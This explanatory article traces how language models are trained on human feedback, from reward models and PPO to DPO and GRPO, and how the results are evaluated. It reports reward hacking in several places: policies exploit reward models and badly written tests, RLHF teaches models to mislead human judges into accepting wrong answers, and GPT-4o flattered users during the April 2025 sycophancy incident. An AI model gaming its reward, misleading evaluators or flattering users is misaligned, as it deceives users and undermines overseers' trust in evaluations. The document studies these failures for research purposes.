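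*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Noam Razin, Zixuan Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write. Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks responses correctly, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives 0.01 to a bad response and 0.02 to a good one, it ranks them correctly, but the policy learns almost nothing from such a small difference. In the paper's experiments, less accurate reward models with more widely spread scores sometimes trained better policies. The same reward model can also work well for one policy and badly for another, because different policies write different responses.

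## Training the language model against the reward model

In 2017, the policy trained against the reward model controlled a simulated robot or played a game, and each action affected what it faced next. A robot that leans too far falls over a moment later, so the policy had to learn over thousands of steps how its movements interacted with the simulator's physics. A language model, by contrast, receives a prompt and adds tokens, which change only the text it is writing. It gets one score when the response ends, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that gives a result after one pull and then starts again.

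WebGPT was a partial exception, because its browser returned a new page after each command. In the other text projects, the difficulty was that a single score had to cover a whole response, which could be up to about 1,000 tokens long in InstructGPT.

### One round of PPO

PPO treats each token as a separate action and repeats the following steps until training ends.

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. InstructGPT's batches had 512 prompts, all written by customers.
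2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the system deducts a KL penalty at every token.
3. A value network estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the amount by which things turned out better than the network had expected.
4. The policy's parameters change so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The value network trains to make better estimates.
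5. The system discards the responses, and the updated policy writes new ones.

The value network turns one score into a signal for every token. Suppose a response has three tokens and scores 0.9. The value network predicted 1.0 before the first token, 1.4 after it and 0.6 after the second. Leaving out the KL penalty, the three changes are +0.4, −0.8 and +0.3, so the second token looks like the mistake. These predictions can be wrong, so PPO usually combines each change with the later ones. Stiennon and colleagues gave each later change 0.95 times the weight of the one before it. The first token's advantage then falls from +0.4 to −0.09, because the response as a whole scored slightly lower than predicted.

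The limit on each update works through a ratio q, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

min(q × A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip holds q between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good token had a probability of 0.10, the policy gains nothing in this round by raising it above 0.12. The ratio has to be exact for this to work. Huang and colleagues therefore turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it gives the same token a different probability each time.

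Their system also gave a fixed score of −1 to every response without an end marker, which taught the policy to finish within the 53-token limit. Ziegler and colleagues had given the same score to story continuations that lacked a full stop in the right place.

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues (summaries) | Stiennon and colleagues (6.7 billion) | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses written in training | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
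| Responses per round | 512 | 256 | 512 |
| Rounds | About 3,900 | About 3,900 | 500 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Strength of KL penalty (β) | 0.03 on Reddit, 0.1 on news | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Value network | Shares the policy's parameters | Separate, starts as the reward model | Separate, starts as the reward model |

Stiennon and colleagues used a value network separate from the policy to protect the pretrained policy. They also trained a version in which the two shared a network, and the separate version reached a clearly higher reward. The separate value network took more memory, but it could start as a copy of the reward model, so it began with some ability to recognize a good summary. Huang and colleagues observed that by the end of training, the value network behaves much like a reward model that scores every token.

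### Where the KL penalty came from

PPO limits how far the policy moves in one round, but over hundreds of rounds the policy can still end up far from where it started. The KL penalty limits its total distance from a fixed reference model. The 2017 method had no such penalty. Its policies started as random networks, which have no behaviour worth preserving.

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks that write music. A network trained to predict the next note produced melodies that wandered without a theme and repeated the same note too often. Rules of music theory could supply a reward, but obeying the rules isn't enough to make a melody good. Earlier researchers had used pretraining only as a starting point for reinforcement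 learning, which then overwrote what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised the new one for departing from it. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing. The group also used the method to design molecules, written as strings of characters, and a higher share of them were chemically valid.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the penalty to dialogue models. They recorded people chatting with more than 40 models and wanted to train a better one from those records alone. The rewards came from signs in what people typed, such as cheerful wording or a long conversation. A model trained this way tends to overrate replies it has no data about, because it cannot try them on anyone and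 correct its estimates. The penalty kept the model close to replies likely to appear in the records.

A policy trained on a frozen reward model is in much the same position, since the reward model's scores are reliable only for text like the text that labelers compared. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty in 2019 and combined it with PPO and a reward learned from comparisons. Their reward for response y to prompt x is

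R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β at 0.05 the deduction is 0.035. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model does earns a small bonus instead. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

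Splitting the logarithm shows that the penalty has two effects. One term, −β log π, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses instead of always giving the same one. The other, +β log ρ, rewards it for text that is likely under the reference model. For the story continuations, labelers judged only how happy or descriptive the text was, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty's second term to keep it coherent and on topic.

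One experiment removed the comparison with the reference language model and used the program that recognises positive reviews as the reward. The policy answered three quite different passages with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the program rated as 99.97 percent likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for randomness, still without a reference model, produced more varied gibberish with the same score. Encouraging variety is therefore not enough to keep a policy writing English, and the comparison with a language model is needed.

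### Setting the strength

Choosing β was awkward because two runs with the same β could end up at very different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the distance and let β vary. After each batch they computed

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. A policy that has drifted too far faces a rising penalty, and one that stays too close faces a falling one. Because β can change by at most 2 percent per batch, doubling it takes at least 35 batches.

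The target was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for happy text, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. At 10 nats, a continuation written by the policy is typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Spread over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

The policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

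Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The formula holds because the average penalised reward of any policy π equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π and π* are the same.

Suppose the reference model gives only two responses to a prompt, the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the second response gets a weight of 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74, against 0.9 for the first. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.55 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. With β at 0.1, the second response's weight is 0.1 × exp(10), about 2,200, and its probability rises above 99.9 percent. A modest change in β can therefore have a large effect on how closely the policy follows the reward. If the reward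 model mistakenly scores the second response above the first, the policy with the weaker penalty will give the worse response almost every time.

By this formula, InstructGPT's penalty was very weak. With β at 0.02, scoring 0.1 higher multiplies a response's relative probability by 148. Training presumably stopped long before the policy got near that optimum. In Ziegler and colleagues' test with the review program, policies were still clearly short of the estimated optimum after two million continuations, and InstructGPT trained on an eighth as many responses. The penalty still mattered, since Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were best with β between 0.01 and 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

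A penalty also won't stop a policy from drifting if the reward model overrates something by enough to outweigh it. Two of the smallest policies that Huang and colleagues trained, with a billion parameters each, drifted to distances of about 50 and 85 nats. At their β of 0.05, the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, but both policies still had a higher penalised reward than the other runs. Some of their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the two policies' summaries over the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time.

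### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. They worried that a large loss would discourage developers from using such methods, or lead users to choose more capable models that had not had this training.

Their remedy was to keep practising the original task. During reinforcement learning they also trained the policy to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and they named this version PPO-ptx. It maximises

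average of R(x, y) + w × average of log π(pretraining text)

with the weight w set at 27.8. For each response the policy wrote, it trained on eight pieces of pretraining text, which doubled the training time. With four pieces, the policy's predictions of ordinary text often got worse during training. With 32, early results suggested better human ratings, but training took several times as long. "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx models.

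The table shows scores for the models with 175 billion parameters, and higher scores are better. In SQuADv2 the model answers questions about a passage, in DROP the questions also need counting or arithmetic, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible ending.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples in the prompt | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
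| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Training with plain PPO reduced the model's ability on every one of these tests, and adding pretraining text restored much of it. On HellaSwag, the model trained with that text scored higher than GPT-3. The results on DROP were unusual. When the prompt had no examples, the model trained only on demonstrations lost almost as much as the PPO model, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. With examples, the demonstration model matched GPT-3 again. It had evidently kept the ability but needed examples to give the kind of answer the test required, perhaps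 because it had learned to reply as an assistant would. The PPO model stayed well below GPT-3 even with examples, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, weights of 20 or more on the pretraining text restored scores on DROP and SQuADv2 with little loss of reward. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty with GPT-3 as the reference, which holds the policy closer to a model that still has the abilities. Even at a β of 2, a hundred times the usual strength, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

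The likely reason is that the two methods use different text. The system computes the KL penalty only on responses to customers' prompts, which seldom resemble a reading test, so the policy can change how it handles such a test without increasing the penalty. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of material, and a policy that gets worse at predicting it loses reward directly. The 2018 Atari agents had a similar safeguard because they kept imitating the recordings throughout reinforcement learning.

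Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to how often labelers preferred the responses, and some abilities still declined with longer training. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below. The technique has nevertheless remained in use. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes adding the same kind of loss, on selected high-quality examples, to keep the model from forgetting them during reinforcement learning.

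### What the training cost

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 64 graphics processors running for five days, compared with about one GPU-day for an Atari run in 2017. Ouyang and colleagues report 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT, about 12 times the compute used for its supervised fine-tuning but only 1.6 percent of that used for GPT-3's pretraining. That is a small added expense for a company that has already paid for the pretraining, and the researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on such training was a better investment than building larger models.

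PPO takes a lot of computing power, in large part because it runs several networks at once. It needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. In the 2020 project all four were the same size, with about 27 billion parameters in total. If OpenAI had done the same for the largest InstructGPT, the four would have had 700 billion. Using a reward model and a value network of 6 billion parameters each brought this down to 362 billion. The policy also has to generate each response one token at a time before it can learn from it, which supervised training avoids.

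### Choosing the best of several responses

PPO is complicated, so researchers soon asked how much of it was needed. The simplest alternative, used in WebGPT, samples n responses from the supervised model, without changing its parameters, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Labelers judged best-of-n and PPO policies about equally good when the policies reached the same average reward, though the PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model. The distance for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 3.2 nats for the best of 64 and 6.6 for the best of 2,048. In WebGPT, choosing among 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning.

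These results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the reward model and that PPO is one of several ways to use it. Best-of-n has to generate n responses every time a user asks a question, whereas PPO needs extra computation only during training. Developers can also combine best-of-n with training by fine-tuning the model on its own best responses. In the final stages of training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta fine-tuned the model on the best of several responses, then applied a method that uses no reinforcement learning.

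### Direct preference optimization

That method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* in 2023. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Any policy can therefore be read as the best policy for some reward. The last term is hard to compute, but comparisons depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. In the example with β at 0.5, the gap between the two rewards can be recovered from the policy's probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, because 0.5 × (log(0.45/0.1) − log(0.55/0.9)) is about 1, which is the actual gap.

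Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the loss that the 2020 project had used for its reward model:

loss = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x)))]

where y_w is again the preferred response. Training on this loss adjusts the language model itself. It needs no separate reward model, no value network and no new responses. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's.

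DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but they can differ in practice. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO models on the same comparisons in the same order. The rewards implied by the DPO models predicted labelers' choices less accurately, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. One possible reason is that a reward model can change its score by adjusting its last layer, while a DPO model has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. The implied rewards of the preferred responses also generally fell during training, so the model was becoming less likely to write even the responses people had chosen. The loss can still decrease when this happens, as long as the implied rewards of the rejected responses fall faster.

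Basic DPO also learns only from responses already collected. The same limitation produced the endless rallies in Pong, though a pretrained model and the comparison with ρ make it less dangerous here. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Shusheng Xu, Wei Fu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming. DPO's advantage is clearest when computing or engineering time is short, but otherwise generating and scoring new responses still seems to help.

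### Simpler reinforcement learning

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Arash Ahmadian, Chris Cremer and colleagues at Cohere kept the fresh responses but dropped most of PPO. Taking the bandit description literally, they argued that if the environment gives one score for a whole response, the response can count as a single action, and there is no need to estimate values for half-finished text. They also noted that PPO's limit on updates was designed for policies that learn from scratch and can easily go wrong. In their runs with pretrained models, the limit took effect less than 5 percent of the time.

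"Back to Basics" returned to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the first is 2.67 above its baseline, the middle two equal theirs, and the last is 2.67 below. On the Reddit summaries, an AI judge preferred this method's output to the human-written summaries 78 percent of the time, against 68 percent for the paper's implementation of PPO.

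A weak PPO baseline could explain some of that gap, because PPO is hard to implement well. To reproduce the 2020 results, Huang and colleagues needed more than 20 implementation details, including several that appeared only in OpenAI's code. With these details in place, GPT-3.5 picked the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model over human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time, and results improved steadily with model size. The two studies used different models and judges, so comparing their win rates can't show which algorithm is better. Together they show that PPO works well when carefully implemented and that much simpler methods can come close to it or beat it. The value network and clipping were therefore probably useful to OpenAI in 2020 and 2022 but not essential to RLHF.

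### Rewards checked by a program

DeepSeek introduced a similar simplification in 2024, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO also has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, and many developers have since adopted it or a variant.

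The larger change in R1 was to the reward. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the code against tests. The score therefore came from the task instead of from people, as it does for an ordinary Atari agent. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it expected the policy to exploit them during a long training run. With a reliable score, the policy can also move further from where it started. DeepSeek set its KL penalty at only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, left the penalty out when it trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models in 2025. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek says that the best penalty strength depends on the subject and that a weak penalty or none works well for mathematics.

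Programs can check only some kinds of work, and a policy can exploit a badly written test just as it can exploit a badly fitted reward model. For general requests, DeepSeek still trained R1 with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit them. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks. These reports come mostly from Chinese companies and non-profits, and they do not cover the whole industry, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their algorithms.

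The tasks have also become less like a bandit problem. Kimi K2's training included software problems in which the model ran commands on a simulated computer, read the results and decided what to do next. An early wrong command can ruin the work that follows, as a bad step can topple a robot, and the final test doesn't show which command caused the failure.

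## Measuring success and recognising failure

The 2017 agents were not given the game score, but Christiano and colleagues could see it, so they could tell that an agent in an endless Pong rally was not winning. Ibarz and colleagues used the hidden score in the same way to detect agents that were exploiting frozen reward models. Text has no such score, so researchers find out whether training has worked by asking people which response is better, the same method they used to collect data for the reward model.

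Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers that trained it. A high win rate then shows that the reward model learned what those labelers choose and the policy learned to produce it, but not that their choices match what the researchers wanted. The smart copiers of 2019 had excellent win rates despite such a mismatch. The researchers published samples so readers could judge for themselves. Later projects added other partial checks, such as new labelers, corrections for length, and tests with known answers.

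### Win rates and their rivals

| Model trained on comparisons | Rival | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations, 2019 | The same model before reinforcement learning | 88% |
| Descriptive continuations, 2019 | The same model before reinforcement learning | 86% |
| Reddit summarizer, 2020, 1.3 billion parameters | Human-written summaries | 61% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 85% |
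| InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | The same size trained on demonstrations only | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

A win rate means little unless the reader knows what the model was compared with. The 88 percent for happy text was measured against a language model that had not been asked to write cheerfully, whereas the 61 percent was measured against text written by people.

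Ziegler and colleagues evaluated the style tasks on 1,024 book passages that the policy had not trained on. Labelers saw four continuations of each passage, two from each of the two models being compared, and the majority of three labelers decided the winner. Both policies had learned from only 5,000 comparisons. Versions trained on 20,000 beat them 52 and 53 percent of the time, margins small enough to be due to chance.

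The published samples show a sameness that the win rate doesn't measure. In one passage, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model has them exchange ordinary greetings with the officer. After the model is trained for happiness, the officer smiles in all three printed continuations. A labeler asked to pick the happiest continuation has little reason to object to this sameness.

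Stiennon and colleagues compared each model's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Labelers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy 61 percent of the time, but preferred those from a supervised model ten times its size only 43 percent of the time. Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45 percent of the summaries from a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter policy, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of that size and 23 percent for the Reddit users. The larger policy outscored the supervised model on every quality that labelers rated, especially coverage of important information. The comparison was slightly unfair to the supervised models because the researchers had trained them at lower numerical precision, but they estimate that this hurt performance less than a 20 percent cut in model size would have.

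Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Both the original labelers and labelers who had produced no training data preferred even the smallest version to the largest GPT-3. The customers had written their prompts for early InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

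FLAN and T0 are collections of existing language tasks, such as classification and translation, rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Both resulting models did worse than InstructGPT and worse than the model trained on some 13,000 demonstrations. Against the latter, the FLAN model won only 30 percent of the time and the T0 model 27 percent. This is probably because the tasks didn't match what customers wanted, which was about 18 percent classification and question answering and about 57 percent open-ended writing and brainstorming. So these two results are as much evidence for using realistic prompts as for learning from comparisons.

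### Correcting for length

The 2020 policies learned to write summaries close to the upper limit of 48 tokens, and labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. To separate length from other qualities, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the labelers' choices:

log odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + c × log(length of A / length of B)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models that wrote the summaries, and c measures how much labelers favour longer summaries. If c were 1, a summary 20 percent longer than the other would win about 55 percent of the time even if the two models were equally strong. Setting the last term to zero gives a prediction of how often A would win if the summaries were the same length.

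With this correction, the larger policy's win rate over the human-written summaries fell from about 70 to about 65 percent. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The correction may remove too much, because it does not separate useful detail from padding, and a longer summary that wins by covering more of the post is a real improvement.

The policy trained on Reddit was also tested on news articles, where its summaries averaged 175 characters and labelers rated them 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size trained on news summaries averaged 300 characters and scored 5.40. Length cannot explain how the shorter summaries came so close. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) likewise found that its RLHF policies wrote longer responses than the supervised model, but still did better after a correction for length.

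Later work on other tasks was less reassuring. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal, Tanya Goyal and colleagues trained policies on a reward based only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning that a learned reward had given. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois, Balázs Galambosi and colleagues showed that one model's win rate was 23 percent when its prompt asked for concise answers and 64 percent when it asked for detailed ones. They corrected for length with a regression much like the one from 2020.

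### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some questions about a response have answers that don't depend on a labeler's preferences, such as whether a summary contains information missing from its source. Ouyang and colleagues found that on customers' tasks of this kind, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of responses, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The InstructGPT paper reports that on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Elsewhere it calls the improvement small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. These results come from human ratings, which were used after Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, two of TruthfulQA's creators, pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains.

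Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar problem with ROUGE, a score based on word overlap. It matched labelers' preferences in about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but in only about 50 percent, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback. An automatic measure that is weak on ordinary model output can therefore become useless on the output of a policy trained to please people.

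For toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3, but the advantage disappeared without the instruction. The least toxic model was the one trained only on demonstrations. However, a model can get a good toxicity score by writing almost nothing, and labelers liked this model's continuations least, possibly because they were very short or broken.

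The tests of bias used pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes. An unbiased model should assign equal probability to the two sentences in a pair, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the model splits its probability 90 to 10, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure, and an instruction to be respectful made it more biased. The measure may overstate this bias, because with that instruction the model seemed more certain of its choices whether or not they followed a stereotype.

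### The missing control

A model trained on comparisons takes more human work than the supervised model it beats. In the 2020 project, the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, while the supervised summarizers learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. A fair baseline would be a model fine-tuned on summaries that trained labelers had written in the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they left this out because it was too expensive. They expected comparisons to work better than demonstrations on tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time, but they did not test this.

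The evaluation of InstructGPT has the same gap. The model won 73 percent of comparisons with the model trained only on demonstrations, but its training also used labelers' rankings of responses to 33,000 more prompts. Nobody trained another model on the extra demonstrations that labelers could have written instead of ranking responses.

The book project came closest to supplying the control at the time. Wu and colleagues tested a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons against an equal number of demonstrations alone. The mixture did better, and its lead would have been larger if they had matched hours of work instead, since comparisons took less time than demonstrations. But the result comes from one task and a 6-billion-parameter model.

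In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fixed the total number of training examples, from 100 to 20,000, and varied the share that were demonstrations rather than comparisons. They ran more than 1,000 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters, covering summarizing, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. Above that, a mixture did best, usually one with more comparisons than demonstrations. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

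Leaving out demonstrations altogether was a mistake, especially in mathematics, where the pretrained model often gave answers without showing its working. Devoting less than 10 percent of the budget to demonstrations at the start raised results on the mathematics test by 15 to 20 percent. This supports the order OpenAI had settled on.

Counting examples equally assumes that a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues cite published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written answer and $0.67 for a human comparison, so the assumption is reasonable or slightly favours demonstrations. The conclusion also held at most other price ratios, failing mainly when budgets were small or when writing an answer cost much less than judging two.

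The study makes it unlikely that the gains from comparisons came only from spending more on human work, but it still isn't quite the experiment missing from 2020. It used direct preference optimization instead of a reward model and PPO, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. For the summarizing task, the demonstrations were again the Reddit users' own summaries, while the comparisons came from OpenAI's trained labelers, so the two kinds of data also differed in quality.

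### Over-optimization

To see what happens when training goes too far, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. They then asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, the predicted score kept rising, but labelers' approval peaked and then fell, until higher predicted scores meant worse summaries.

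The most extreme published samples come from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the two final policies. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a colleague followed the same pattern, in which someone stubbornly does something despite a reasonable compromise offer and the text ends with a misspelled plea for help. The summaries still convey the gist of each post. The pleas may reflect the same shortcut that led the smaller reward model to favour a pointless "What should I do?" at the end of a summary.

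The strength of the penalty determined how far a policy drifted. For 1.3-billion-parameter policies trained on this reward model, halving the penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the distance fivefold, from 3.8 to 19 nats.

Over-optimisation also happens with metrics that aren't learned, such as ROUGE. When the researchers used ROUGE to choose the best of many summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward model. The learned reward was the better target, but it too should not be maximised without limit.

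Measuring such curves with people is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they trained policies on a smaller model's score while tracking the hidden gold score, much as Christiano and colleagues had tracked the points in Pong.

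The gold score followed simple curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how fast true quality improves at first, and b describes how fast exploitation of the reward model's errors cancels that improvement. Both constants differ between the two methods. If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = 2 (4 nats), equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 responses. By d = 4 (16 nats), the gain has fallen to zero.

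Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, let the policy improve more before its gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size gave little benefit. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one but did not over-optimize sooner. In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

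The gold model is also a language model trained on comparisons, so it probably shares some errors with the smaller models that would never show up as a gap between the two scores. The shape of the curves is therefore more trustworthy than any particular stopping point. A developer training on real human preferences has no gold score to locate the peak, so they still have to ask people.

### Fluent failures

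Garbled summaries are easy to recognise, but the output of the 2019 sign-flip bug was more worrying because it would have passed a check for fluency. The penalised reward was r − β × log(π/ρ). Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives −r + β × log(π/ρ), which also rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language, and Ziegler and colleagues would have expected that to produce gibberish. But the bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, and the two reversals evidently cancelled for that term. This left −r − β × log(π/ρ), which still penalises the policy for moving away from ordinary language.

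Hedging is a milder failure of the same kind, since a cautious answer can look responsible. InstructGPT's reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin was one example. Another was its answer to the question of why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It said that there was no clear answer but many theories, some of which it attributed to experts, and it mentioned the lack of scientific evidence only near the end. The hedging made nonsense sound balanced. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model went along with false assumptions because few training prompts contained any.

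If researchers know the right answers and the judges do not, they can test whether training on human approval makes errors harder to notice. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues did so in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long passages. People had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's answers, which a win rate would have recorded as progress, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

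### Flattery

The best-documented failure in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI's account of the failure, describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

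The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's usual measurements had not caught the problem. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release. This account comes only from OpenAI and doesn't include experiments showing how much each change contributed.

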